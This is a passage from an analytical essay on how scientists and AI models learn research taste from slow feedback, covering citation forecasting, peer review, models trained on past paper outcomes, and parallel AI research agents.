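Suppose Marta is choosing between two families of sulphide, one of which contains germanium, an expensive element. Her early signal is the conductivity of a pilot sample, scored from 0 to 5. She cares about how many groups will be using the material eight years later. Records of older materials, all of them cheap, show that each extra point of conductivity brought ten more groups. The germanium sample scores 4 and the other scores 3, so based on these records she would expect ten more groups to use the germanium material.

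But the price of germanium puts off twenty groups that would otherwise have used the material. The true difference is

$$10\times(4-3)-20=-10$$

Marta's signal is accurate, and conductivity does attract users, but she still picks the worse direction. Measuring a hundred more samples would only make her more confident in the ten-group advantage. She could fix the forecast by adding price as a second signal, and Athey and colleagues recommend using several signals for this reason. But she must first know that price matters, and with an unfamiliar material she may find out only when other groups fail to adopt it.

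Hidden common causes produce a different error. Suppose past papers with 10 more first-year citations ended up with 50 more in total, but half of that gap arose because famous authors get more of both. If Marta gives a talk that brings 10 early citations, she should expect 25 more in total, not 50. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this kind of confounding leads to overestimates. Such confounding can even produce the surrogate paradox, where a change improves the early signal but worsens the late outcome.

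Research directions also violate the first assumption, because nobody assigns them at random. A chemist may choose the sulphides because she already owns the right furnace, and both her pilot results and her final results will then look better than another chemist's would.

### Early citations and journal prestige

The easiest early signals to test are citations and the journal a paper appeared in. Stegehuis, Litvak and Waltman (2015), in *Predicting the long-term citation impact of recent publications*, used both to forecast citations to 56,207 physics papers from 1984. They thought a single predicted number would be misleading, so they predicted a range of possible totals:

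$$q_p=C_p\,F^{\beta_p}\,(c_1+0.5)^{\gamma_p}$$

Here $q_p$ is the number of later citations that a share $p$ of similar papers will not exceed, $F$ is the journal's Impact Factor, and $c_1$ is the number of citations by the end of the year after publication. The other three numbers come from fitting the model to past papers. Both signals improved the forecast, but $\beta_p$ and $\gamma_p$ were smaller for high values of $p$, so early evidence was less useful for predicting how many citations the most successful papers would receive.

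Their model also predicted too few citations when they fitted it to papers from 1990 and applied it to papers from 2000. Only about 43% of the later papers fell below their predicted median, when half should have. Reference lists had grown longer, so papers in general were getting more citations. Dividing every count by the average for its year solved the problem. A scientist who learned in 1990 what a promising citation count looks like would have needed to make the same correction by 2000, but probably wouldn't have noticed the change.

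Abramo, D'Angelo and Felici (2019), in *Predicting publication long-term impact*, followed 123,128 Italian papers for nine years. Citations up to the end of the publication year, combined with the journal's Impact Factor, explained 28% of the variation in nine-year citations. One year later the figure was 58%, and after three years it was 80%, though the nine-year count includes the early citations. The Impact Factor improved the predictions for the first two years and then added almost nothing.

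The forecast's accuracy varied widely around this average. After three years, it explained 74% of the variation among the most cited quarter of papers, but only 10% in the quarter second from the bottom. For the 14% of papers that still had no citations, prestige explained almost nothing. So by year three, a scientist can learn a fair amount about the prospects of a paper that has started well, but she can't tell whether a bad start will last. A bad start is also when she is most likely to be thinking of giving up the research direction.

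### Predicting clinical use

Early citations can also help predict uses outside basic research. In *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research*, Hutchins, Davis and colleagues (2019) trained a program to predict whether a clinical trial or guideline would ever cite a paper. The program used the paper's subject, how fast it was gathering citations and what kinds of papers cited it. With two years of data, 84% of the program's predictions were right.

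That figure is less impressive than it looks. The researchers compare it with 19% by chance, which seems to be the share of papers that received a clinical citation. If so, someone who answered "no" for every paper would be right 81% of the time. A better measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of clinically cited papers that the program found with the share of its positive predictions that were correct. The program scored 0.56, about what it would get if both shares were 56%. That is useful to a funder sorting thousands of papers, but it gives a scientist only weak evidence about a single paper.

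The kind of citation mattered more than the number. Hutchins and colleagues took papers whose prospects had risen in their third year and replaced the new citations with copies of the old ones. Only 35% of the papers still moved up. Citations from research on human disease and treatment helped most. Marta could likewise check who is citing her, since nine citations from battery engineers may mean more for practical use than thirty from theorists.

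The program also did better than experts who had rated papers for their likely benefit to health, with an F1 score of 0.68 against 0.52. The comparison favours the program, because the experts had not been asked to predict clinical citations. A clinical citation is itself only an early signal, since most trials don't lead to a new treatment, and important work can go without one. The researchers found that clinical articles had cited the key work behind every Nobel Prize in medicine from 1995 to 2018 except the one for discovering how the body's daily clock works. Four founding papers on the clock, published in 1984, still had no clinical citations two years after the prize.

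### What referees can see

A referee's opinion arrives within months and, unlike a citation count, comes from someone who has probably read the paper. In 2014 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its 1,678 submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment, report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that each committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. After correcting for harsh and lenient referees, they estimate that half the variation in scores came from opinions that other referees didn't share.

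Seven years later they compared the scores with citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that the referees identified poor papers well but were bad at recognizing good ones. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

*Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) suggests another reason for the low figure. Accepted papers all have high scores, and scores that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with anything. If scores and the logarithms of citations followed bell curves with an overall correlation of 0.3, we would expect a correlation of about 0.22 among the rejected papers and 0.15 among the accepted quarter. The measured 0.05 is two standard errors below 0.15, so the narrow range probably explains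 much of the drop, though perhaps not all. Consistent with this, *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) finds correlations of 0.09 to 0.19 among accepted papers at later NeurIPS conferences and at ICLR, a similar conference.

Referees seem to be even worse at predicting which papers will change a field's course. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) measured the disruptiveness of ICLR papers, which is roughly how far later work builds on a paper instead of on earlier work. Accepted and rejected papers had almost the same average, and 10.3% of rejected papers reached the top tenth, compared with 9.5% of accepted papers. A narrow range of referee scores can't explain this result, because the comparison includes the rejected papers.

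Authors may be better than referees at judging which of their papers will be cited most. Just after the submission deadline for a 2023 machine-learning conference, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025, *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*) asked people who had submitted several papers to rank them. Over 16 months, authors' favourites among their accepted papers averaged 27 citations and their least favourites 14. Among the same authors' papers, those the referees scored highest averaged 26 and those they scored lowest 18, a gap that could be due to chance. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one author, though five had been ranked last by at least one.

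This is some of the best evidence that scientists can recognize good work before any verdict arrives. But the authors were judging finished papers, not directions they had yet to pursue, and they may have promoted their favourites harder, which would raise citations regardless of quality.

#### Novel work before and after the results

In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) found that novel manuscripts were more likely than conventional ones to be accepted at 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They measured novelty by how rarely other papers had cited the same pairs of journals together. The most novel fifth of manuscripts had an acceptance rate 5.9 percentage points higher than the least novel fifth, when the average rate was 32%. Much of this difference came from editors, who preferred novel papers even when referees were equally enthusiastic.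 But the researchers couldn't trace nearly half of the papers rejected by *Cell*, one of the main journals in the study. If novel papers were less likely to be published anywhere after a rejection, the true advantage is smaller.

Studies of grant competitions often find that reviewers favour conservative projects. Teplitskiy and colleagues use a model by Gross and Bergstrom to explain the contrast with journal review. Most experts doubt a surprising idea beforehand. The author of a paper can overcome that doubt with results, but a grant applicant doesn't have any yet. The same fair-minded referee could therefore turn down a proposal and, three years later, welcome the paper that came out of it.

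This makes it harder to learn quickly. A referee's opinion is most useful to Marta when she is choosing a direction, but that is also when it is most likely to count against a novel idea. A rejection may also mean that the verdict never arrives. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite an estimate that scientists abandon between a third and a half of the projects that funders reject. Nobody then finds out whether the referees were wrong, which is the hot stove effect that Hogarth and colleagues describe.

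### Where a mentor's judgement comes from

A mentor can give feedback even faster. In the exercise Olah recommends, a student writes down thirty ideas and an experienced researcher rates them in an afternoon. By the earlier count, a mentor who picks the better of two kinds of direction 80% of the time saves the student about 36 verdicts of her own. But a student with no other evidence will be right at most 80% of the time, however many ideas she brings.

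Part of a mentor's knowledge comes from verdicts on the mentor's own choices. If each verdict takes eight years, a mentor in year 30 of a career has verdicts only on choices from years 0 to 22, made 19 years ago on average. The rest of the knowledge comes from colleagues, reading and the mentor's own adviser, whose verdicts are older still. A student who adopts the mentor's views before seeing any outcome is doing something close to temporal-difference learning, and she takes on the mentor's errors along with the knowledge.

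Like Marta, mentors have had far more feedback on experiments than on research directions, so they are probably better at predicting whether a project will work than whether anyone will care. A student may not be able to tell which advice is more reliable, because the mentor can sound equally confident about both.

Inherited errors are also hard to notice. Students of the same mentor tend to make the same mistakes, and when they later referee one another's papers, their agreement looks like confirmation. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both just counted references. Since some errors are unavoidable, Cortes and Lawrence would prefer errors that vary between committees, so that the same kind of paper isn't rejected every time.

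### More loops, but with a bias

Scientists get many more early signals than verdicts, and some of those signals are informative, so it is probably too strong to say that scientists learn mainly from completed feedback loops. The important question is how learning from many slightly biased signals affects them.

Suppose bold directions are better than safe ones by 0.44 standard deviations, the gap used earlier for graded verdicts. An early signal is as noisy as a verdict but understates the value of bold work by a fixed amount. A scientist collects early signals on both kinds of direction and chooses the kind with the higher average. The table shows how often she correctly chooses the bold kind.

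| Signals on each kind | No bias | Bias of 0.3 against bold work | Bias of 0.6 against bold work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 79% | 60% | 38% |
| 70 | More than 99% | 80% | 17% |
| 700 | Almost 100% | More than 99% | Less than 1% |

If verdicts were unbiased, seven on each kind, about as many as she would receive in a career, would let her choose correctly 79% of the time. With a bias of 0.3, she needs ten times as many signals to do equally well, which can be worthwhile if signals are easy to get. With a bias of 0.6, which is larger than the real difference, she chooses correctly less often than she would by tossing a coin, and every extra signal makes her more likely to choose wrongly.

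A researcher can't easily measure the bias in her early signals, because she has to compare them with verdicts and she has few verdicts. A whole field has many more, so the library that Athey and colleagues propose would make more sense for a discipline than for one laboratory. It would still cover only the kinds of work that people had already followed to a verdict.

For ordinary projects in an established line of research, the bias is probably small, because past work is a fair guide and the people judging the project are also its likely users. The bias is worst for highly novel work that will matter mainly in another field. Papers of this kind gain citations slowly at first and tend to appear in less prestigious journals. Grant reviewers doubt the work before there are results, and a mentor trained in the home discipline may not know the people who would eventually use it. Marta can't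 cancel these errors by combining the signals, because they are all biased in the same direction. If she drops the direction in year 2 because of these signals, she will never get the verdict that could have shown her they were wrong.

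## AI trained on the outcomes of past research

Marta has to wait to learn how her own research directions turn out, but the outcomes of millions of older papers are already known. The fifth premise of the argument from slow feedback is that AI learners can escape the limits of a human career, and training on these outcomes is one way to do so. In retrospective training, a model sees a description of past research without its outcome, predicts the outcome, and learns from the actual result.

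### Learning to judge from citations

Tong and colleagues trained language models in this way on 2.1 million papers from a large online preprint archive. They paired papers from the same narrow field and about the same date, and kept a pair only if one paper had at least eight more citations than the other and the difference was at least 30% of the higher count. This gave them 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

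During training, the model reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, reasons in writing about which has more citations, and answers A or B. It does this eight times for each pair. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The training program then scores each answer against the group:

$$a_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If six of the eight answers are right, $\bar r=0.75$ and $s\approx 0.43$, so each right answer scores about $+0.58$ and each wrong one about $-1.73$. The program then changes the model to make text like that in the high-scoring answers more likely and text like that in the low-scoring ones less likely. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair.

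The reward doesn't show which part of the reasoning was sound, so the model faces the same credit-assignment problem as Marta. But it can repeat the exercise hundreds of thousands of times.

Tong and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 new pairs in which one paper had at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. Each pair was shown in both orders, and an answer counted only if the model picked the right paper both times, so random guessing would score 25%. They also tested the models on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, later than any of the training papers.

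| Model | Main test, before training | Main test, after | 2025 papers, before | 2025 papers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 58.1% | 77.3% | 64.7% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 69.7% | 82.7% | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 81.6% | – | – | – |

GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model, scored within about a point of the best of the trained models without any of this training. Retrospective training clearly taught the small models something, but a large model may pick up much of the same knowledge from ordinary text.

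Some of what the models learned carried over to other fields. When the researchers trained the larger Qwen3 model only on computer science, it scored 76.4% on the main test, achieving about half the gain from full training. The fully trained version improved from 65.0% to 70.6% on 160 pairs of biology papers, although the training data included no biology. Its accuracy at predicting referees' scores at a machine-learning conference rose from 76.8% to 88.5%, but those pairs compared some of the best-rated papers with some of the worst.

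### From judging papers to proposing ideas

A model that can compare papers can also be used to train another model to propose ideas. Tong and colleagues had a second model write several follow-up ideas for each of 4,000 highly cited papers from 2025. The first model then compared every pair of ideas for the same paper, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won.

Three strong language models then voted on whether the new ideas would be cited more than ideas from the same model before training. The larger version's new ideas won 81.5% of the time. With a judge that had no citation training, the ideas still won 73.0% of the time, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the record of past citations. Nobody carried out any of the ideas. The voters were also language models, with much the same task as the judge. If they share its biases, the high win rate could partly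 reflect ideas that language models tend to rate highly.

### Learning from journals and experiments

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models on where papers were published rather than on citations. They object to citations partly because nobody has them when deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing. They sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers, reduced each article to its research question and theoretical framing, and trained models to predict the tier, using about 2,100 to 5,600 examples per field.

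On articles from after June 2025, the accuracy of the best model for each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Guessing would score 25%. In management, the best model scored 59.2%, compared with 41.6% for the majority vote of a panel of 48 journal editors and board members, excluding ties, and an average of 31.1% for eleven leading language models.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap in judgement between the experts and the trained model. The experts roughly agreed on which ideas were better but drew the boundaries between tiers in different places, whereas the model had seen 4,479 examples of where those boundaries lie. When Gong and colleagues instead asked models to pick the better of two management ideas, a trained GPT-4.1 scored 84.3% and the untrained version 76.0%. Much of the large advantage in the four-tier test may therefore come from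 learning how the journals are graded.

Researchers can find out relatively quickly whether a method works. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two methods from an AI conference paper would win on more benchmarks. They took both methods from the same paper because results from different papers often depend on different experimental settings. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, gave it a tool for finding earlier papers, and tested it on 1,585 newer pairs. It chose the correct method 77% of the time, compared with about 51% before training.

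The researchers also had 25 specialists in language processing judge 45 of the pairs, with five voting on each. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs and the trained system on 29. The system was also tested on 33 pairs from unpublished projects, which had taken other researchers an average of 103 hours each. It was right on 21 of them, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence that the skill extends beyond published work.

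Later projects have extended this approach. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) used results from public leaderboards and found that small trained models matched or outperformed leading general models. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) drew on more than 2,600 records of AI experiments. Knowledge from earlier experiments raised the rank correlation between a model's predictions and the results of new experiments by 0.27.

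Written reasoning sometimes helped in this training and sometimes hurt. Gong and colleagues' management model scored only 40.3% when they rewarded it for reasoning to the right tier. Wen and colleagues' system fell to about 48% when they trained it on its own explanations. They suspect that a model that starts near chance produces unsound explanations, so it has little to learn from them. This could be why reasoning worked for Tong and colleagues, whose larger model already chose the right paper about 70% of the time before training.

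### Hindsight and one scientist's taste

These models all learn what a whole field rewards. Fan and colleagues tried to predict the preferences of individual researchers. Their "student" model scores a research proposal using only what was known when the proposal could have been written. A "teacher" model is then given evidence of what happened later, identifies the student's mistakes, and revises the student's written scoring guide, rules and notes. A separate check rejects any revision that reveals the outcome. The underlying language model doesn't change.

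They then adapted the system to seven researchers in quantum algorithms, using 15 comparisons from each, and tested it on ten more from each. On a measure that gives more weight to confident choices, it scored 0.693, while the best alternative method scored 0.642. But the system had scored 0.680 before it learned anything about the individuals, and the gain of 0.013 amounts to about one of the 70 test comparisons. Its score seems to come almost entirely from judgement that the researchers share.

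Hindsight appeared to help with this shared judgement. With a smaller language model, the system agreed with the reference answers on 66.7% of proposal pairs when the teacher could see later evidence, and on 53.3% when it couldn't. All the reported scores are multiples of one thirtieth, so the test probably had only about 30 pairs, which would make the gap about four pairs. The reference answers came from a panel of language models that had seen the later evidence, so they are closer to informed opinions than to outcomes.

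### Where models do poorly

Results from other tests are much less favourable. *TastyBench* asked models from late 2025 to rank 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how fast they had gathered citations in their first 15 months. The models saw a summary of each method without its results, and all of them did badly, even when the prompt told them to focus only on citations. *TastyBench* did not test people, so the task may be just as hard for them.

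*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used researchers' judgements instead of outcomes. A language model wrote proposals for AI safety research, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. At first the researchers agreed with one another about 53% of the time, little better than chance. Baig and colleagues then had each researcher discuss disagreements with a partner, and kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and whose judgements the researchers felt strongly confident about. For the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate that another researcher would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most of the others were indistinguishable from chance.

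The models in *TASTE* also gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its question about AI safety. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals responding to the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) set language models a harder task. They gave the models the literature of four areas of AI up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with human papers published in 2026. They measured how much of the papers' content (problem, motivation, approach and plan) also appeared in the proposals. Human papers matched one another on only about 12% of this content, and the proposals matched the human papers at about 18% of that rate. The proposals matched most often on problems and motivations, and almost never on approach.

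Proposals that didn't match the human papers might still have been good ideas that people had missed. Eleven reviewers scored 96 proposals and 96 human papers for expected success, without being told which was which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the human papers averaged 71 and the proposals 50. Proposals that resembled no human paper scored lowest, at 47. But the reviewers were also only predicting, and they correctly identified most of the proposals as the work of AI, which may have affected their scores.

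### Why the results diverge

The table shows how differently these projects define the task.

| Source | What the model sees | What it must produce | Trained for the task? | Best or typical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Titles and abstracts of finished papers | The more-cited of two papers | Yes | 83% |
| Gong and colleagues | Research question and framing | One of four journal tiers | Yes | 55% to 86% |
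| Wen and colleagues | Two methods, without results | The winner on benchmarks | Yes | 77% |
| Fan and colleagues | Two proposals | One researcher's preference | Yes | 0.69 |
| *TastyBench* | Summaries of methods | A ranking by citation speed | No | Poor |
| Baig and colleagues | Two proposals | Experts' preference | No | 60% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Literature up to 2025 | Proposals like the papers of 2026 | No | 18% of the human level |

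The trained models did better than the untrained ones, but GPT-5.4 did well on Tong and colleagues' test without that training, so training doesn't explain everything. Accuracy probably also depends on how much the two options differ. Suppose a model's estimate of the difference between two projects is the true difference plus a random error that follows a bell curve. If it picks the better project 83% of the time when the difference is large, it will do so 68% of the time when the difference is half as large and 59% when it is a quarter as large. The same level of skill could therefore produce both Tong and colleagues' 83% and Fable 5's 60%.

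Tong and colleagues' test included only pairs in which one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other. The papers in *TastyBench* all dealt with similar problems and had at least 20 citations. In *TASTE*, the same language model wrote every proposal, but a researcher had to see a clear difference between the two proposals in each pair.

The models also receive different amounts of evidence. An abstract usually reports what the researchers found, so Tong and colleagues' model evaluates finished work, as a journal referee does. Marta had no results in year 0, so the projects that removed the results set a task closer to hers. Even in those projects, most of the descriptions were written after the work was complete, when the researchers had probably already dropped the parts that failed.

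Finally, recognising a good idea is much easier than coming up with one. A guesser choosing between two options has a good chance of being right, while *IdeaTaste* requires a model to think of the same approach as somebody else out of all the possible ones. A model could score low on that task and still have good judgement about ideas it is given.

### How old the labels are

A database can supply a label (the recorded outcome a model learns from) immediately, but the outcome may not be final. Tong and colleagues' training papers run to the end of 2024, and they seem to have collected the citation counts in December 2025. By then a paper from 2010 had been gathering citations for fifteen years, but one from December 2024 for only one year. They also tested their model on 2025 papers, using citation counts taken on 22 July 2026, when the papers were between about seven and nineteen months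 old. The model can therefore predict early citation counts for new papers, but this is weaker evidence that it can predict the final outcome.

The two papers in the earlier table of citation histories show how a label assigned soon after publication can mislead. If they came from the same field and date, the labels the training rule would give them would depend on when someone counted their citations.

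| Years since publication | Citations, eventual 499 | Citations, eventual 52 | Label under the training rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 19 | The second paper is better |
| 2 | 33 | 33 | None, because the counts are equal |
| 5 | 113 | 47 | The first paper is better |

Because the rule requires the winner to lead by eight citations, a paper with fewer than eight can appear only as the loser. Training on a sleeping beauty before it attracts attention can therefore teach the model only that work of its kind fails. Highly novel papers tend to trail in citations for their first two years, so labels based on early counts will probably also teach a model to undervalue novelty. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers become influential late, and suggest modelling how citations grow over time.

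A model with this problem could still be highly accurate, because slow but very successful papers are rare. If they are as rare elsewhere as in the fifty-year physics sample, about 3% of random pairs contain one. A model that got every one of those pairs wrong would lose only about three percentage points of accuracy, even on a test with fully mature labels.

Training only on older papers gives citations time to accumulate, but it excludes recent work. In 2025, a model that required ten years of citations for every paper could learn only from work published by 2015, two years before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Gong and colleagues tested the effect of using older examples in management research. Their model scored 46.7% on articles from the second half of 2025 onwards when trained on articles from 2015 to 2020, compared with 58.3% when trained on recent examples.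 The version trained on older articles placed about 50% too many articles in the top tier because competition for those journals had since become tougher.

The older examples lost about a third of their value over a lag of roughly five years, measuring value as performance above the 25% expected from guessing. That corresponds to a half-life of about eight years, longer than the five years assumed earlier for Marta's lessons. The older set was also a quarter smaller, so ageing probably accounts for only part of the loss.

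Labels that are complete when the paper appears avoid this trade-off, but they measure something narrower. A benchmark result can show that a method works without showing whether anyone will need it. A journal's decision reflects what editors and referees thought before other scientists had used the work, so it is an early signal with its own biases. Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit a preference for incremental work over novel work. No dataset can yet contain the long-term outcome Marta is waiting for when the research direction is recent.

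### More data removes noise but not bias

Even a mature label can credit the wrong thing. Suppose a model estimates how much better one kind of direction is than another from $n$ labels. Each label contains a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and all of them share the same bias $b$. The typical error of the average is

$$\sqrt{b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

As $n$ grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays constant. The table compares about one career's worth of verdicts with larger datasets, using $\sigma=1$.

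| Number of labels | Error with no bias | Error with a bias of 0.1 | Error with a bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 720,341 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

With a bias of 0.1, more than 700,000 labels are no more informative than 100 unbiased ones. With a bias of 0.3, they are as informative as about 11, fewer than a scientist might collect in a career. However, the scientist's own verdicts would usually be biased too. If the same fashions and reputations distort them, her error is 0.40 and the model's is 0.30. The model's error is smaller because it has removed the noise, but it will also be much more confident in its wrong answer.

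Careful matching can reduce the bias itself. Tong and colleagues pair papers from the same narrow field and period, which removes much of the effect of a funding surge, since it would have raised both papers' citations. They also built a test of 541 pairs in which the same computer scientist was linked to both papers. Training still improved accuracy on this test by at least eight points, so the model hadn't simply learned to recognise the work of famous people. When Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing methods, their system still performed well.

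These checks show that the models' predictions don't depend heavily on fame, but the checks don't correct the labels. Recent papers gained 24 extra citations after a Hughes appointment, three times the margin needed to decide a training pair. If well-known scientists favour particular topics or writing styles, a model can learn to rate those higher without being given any names.

#### Directions that nobody took

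Scientists publish little about the directions they rejected at the start or abandoned after a bad pilot, and this is the largest gap in the record. *TastyBench* lists this among its weaknesses. It includes only published papers whose experiments had mostly succeeded, so it can't show whether a model recognises an idea that won't work. A model that learns from such papers is limited in the same way, because it can compare successes of different sizes but has few complete failures to learn from.

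The record also can't show what would have happened if more people had tried an unpopular direction. If chemists avoided one family of electrolytes for thirty years because of an early disappointment, a model trained on their papers would learn to avoid it too. This is the hot stove effect across a whole field. Adding more papers by the same chemists wouldn't help, because they all avoided those electrolytes.

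This matters most when a model proposes ideas of its own. A judge trained on human papers has little basis for scoring an idea unlike any of them, and a model trained to score well with that judge will probably stay close to what people already do. Language models' ideas may already be narrow in range. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compared human and model ideas that started from the same literature, and found that the models' ideas covered a substantially narrower range of problems and contributions.

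Retrospective training also adds throughput but little depth. The 720,341 pairs are a single batch of other people's choices, and none of them shows how the model's own proposals turn out. Somebody has to carry out those proposals to learn that.

### Keeping later knowledge out

A model can also appear to predict an outcome that was described in its general training data. If that data included text from 2025, it may have contained hundreds of later articles praising a 2015 paper. The model could then pick the more-cited paper from memory, which would not help with a new proposal. GPT-5.4's high score on papers published up to 2024 may partly reflect this kind of leakage.

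The standard safeguard is a cutoff test, which uses only research that appeared after the model's training data ends. Wen and colleagues required at least one method in each test pair to be newer than June 2024, GPT-4.1's cutoff, and allowed their search tool to retrieve only older papers. Developers don't always disclose a cutoff, so Tong and colleagues used each model's release date as the latest possible cutoff. Training still improved accuracy by about 12 points on 194 pairs of papers from September to December 2025, after both Qwen3 models were released.

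A cutoff on publication date doesn't necessarily keep later knowledge out of the labels. Tong and colleagues trained on papers published before 2025, but the citation counts for those papers seem to include most of 2025, so they reflect what was fashionable that year, which nobody could have known in January. A strict test would use only citations received before the first test paper appeared. The leak probably helped little, because the larger model was only slightly more accurate on papers from January to July (83.4%) than on those from September to December (81.4%).

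Access to later knowledge doesn't guarantee success. The models in *TastyBench* dated from long after the early 2024 papers they had to rank, but still ranked them badly. In *IdeaTaste*, two of the six models dated from before 2026 and couldn't have been trained on any of the comparison papers. They reached about 26% of the human level on ideas, while the four newer models, which might have been trained on some of those papers, reached 14%. Fan and colleagues kept later evidence out of their student's instructions, but they didn't control for whether the underlying language model had been trained on it.

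Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much earlier cutoff. He would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. If the training text contained nothing later, the model couldn't succeed by remembering the answer. But whoever ran the test would already know that gravity was a good problem to set, so the model would have to solve the problem but not choose it.

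A version closer to Marta's decision would give the model descriptions of many research directions open in 1911, including ones that led nowhere, and ask which deserved the next ten years of work. After more than a century, most of the outcomes are known, even for sleeping beauties such as Pearson's 1901 paper. An early cutoff therefore addresses both leakage and immature labels. However, far less text survives from before 1911, so a failure might show only that the model had too little to learn from.

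## AI learning from research it carries out itself

A model trained on old papers can't learn how its own proposals would turn out until someone tests them. AI systems can now do much of that work themselves, at least when an experiment needs only a computer. If they also learn from the results, they might test and learn from more ideas in a month than a scientist does in a career. But they would still have to wait for each result, so slow experiments would limit their learning as much as a scientist's.

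### What an AI researcher can speed up

Oliver Sourbut argues that nobody can skip exploration. He starts from three things that determine how much a researcher learns: how many experiments she runs, how far she can generalise from each result, and how informative her experiments are. Taste and careful reasoning about what to try next both make experiments more informative.

Besides pooling the experience of many copies, an AI system could use its speed to think at length about each result before choosing the next experiment. Sourbut names three ways AI could get better at choosing experiments: gathering far more observations than people do, learning more about research taste from each one, or making up for weak taste by deliberating much longer. Sourbut expects deliberation to bring steeply diminishing returns, though extreme speed might compensate. Laboratory logs and interviews with researchers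 could also give AI a head start, but much of what researchers know is never written down.

### A thousand copies

Running more copies of an AI system, like enlarging a laboratory, raises throughput but leaves depth unchanged. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner built AI agents that look for ways to train bad behaviour, such as deception, out of small language models. Five agents work in parallel for up to 48 hours and test roughly 150 methods in total, but each agent tests only about 30. A training run takes about 30 minutes, but an agent that uses the full 48 hours spends about 96 minutes on each method because it also has to read, write code and wait for an evaluation.

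Suppose agents kept up that pace for ten years, each testing one method at a time. The table compares them with AI systems that run five-year clinical trials, also one at a time.

| | Training runs, 96 minutes a round | Clinical trials, five years a round |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts, one agent | 55,000 | 2 |
| Depth, one agent | 55,000 | 2 |
| Verdicts, a thousand agents | 55 million | 2,000 |
| Depth, a thousand agents | 55,000 | 2 |
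| Depth if each round takes half as long | 110,000 | 4 |

Running a thousand AI agents in parallel produces more results, but it requires a thousand times as many processors, or enough patients for a thousand trials. The agents can fit more successive rounds of research into a given period only if they shorten each round. If design and analysis take up one year of a five-year trial, an AI system that did both instantly would still need four years to follow the patients, so ten years would still allow only two trials in succession.

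Running experiments in successive rounds matters most when each improvement builds on the last. Suppose every experiment changes the current best method by a random amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. If five agents each try one change per round for 30 rounds, keeping the best change from each round, they gain about 1.16 points a round, or 35 in all. If 150 agents instead try one change each in a single round, the total number of changes is the same, but the best one gains only about 2.6 points. Even a thousand agents in a single round would gain only 3.2. Real gains shrink as a method gets better and don't always add up, so this example exaggerates the advantage of working in rounds, but working in rounds would probably still be better.

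Copies of one model also tend to produce the same ideas. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. When the agents chose their own starting points, they soon converged on a few approaches. They progressed faster and reached a better result when each began with a different direction. Sharing findings also seems to help. On one problem, Chen and colleagues' five agents closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score when they could read one another's findings and 17.1% when they could not, though each condition was run only once.

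### Training on long tasks

Within a project, an agent can act on earlier results just by keeping notes. Developers who also want the model to bring better judgement to its next project have to train it on outcomes, which is expensive when tasks are long.

Ajeya Cotra put a number on the expense in her 2020 forecast of the computing power that transformative AI would need. Her effective horizon length is how much experience, measured in seconds, a model must process on average before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. The cost of training is then

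$$C=F\times H\times N$$

where $F$ is the computation the model uses per second of experience, $H$ is the effective horizon length and $N$ is the number of samples it needs, which grows with the size of the model. If next-word prediction has a horizon of about a second, a task that takes an hour and ends in a single grade could cost up to 3,600 times as much for the same number of samples.

In practice, long tasks have been less of an obstacle than the formula suggests. Much of a language model's training is next-word prediction, yet these models can now carry out research projects that last two days. Skills learned from quick feedback evidently transfer to longer tasks, at least in part. The formula still applies to whatever doesn't transfer.

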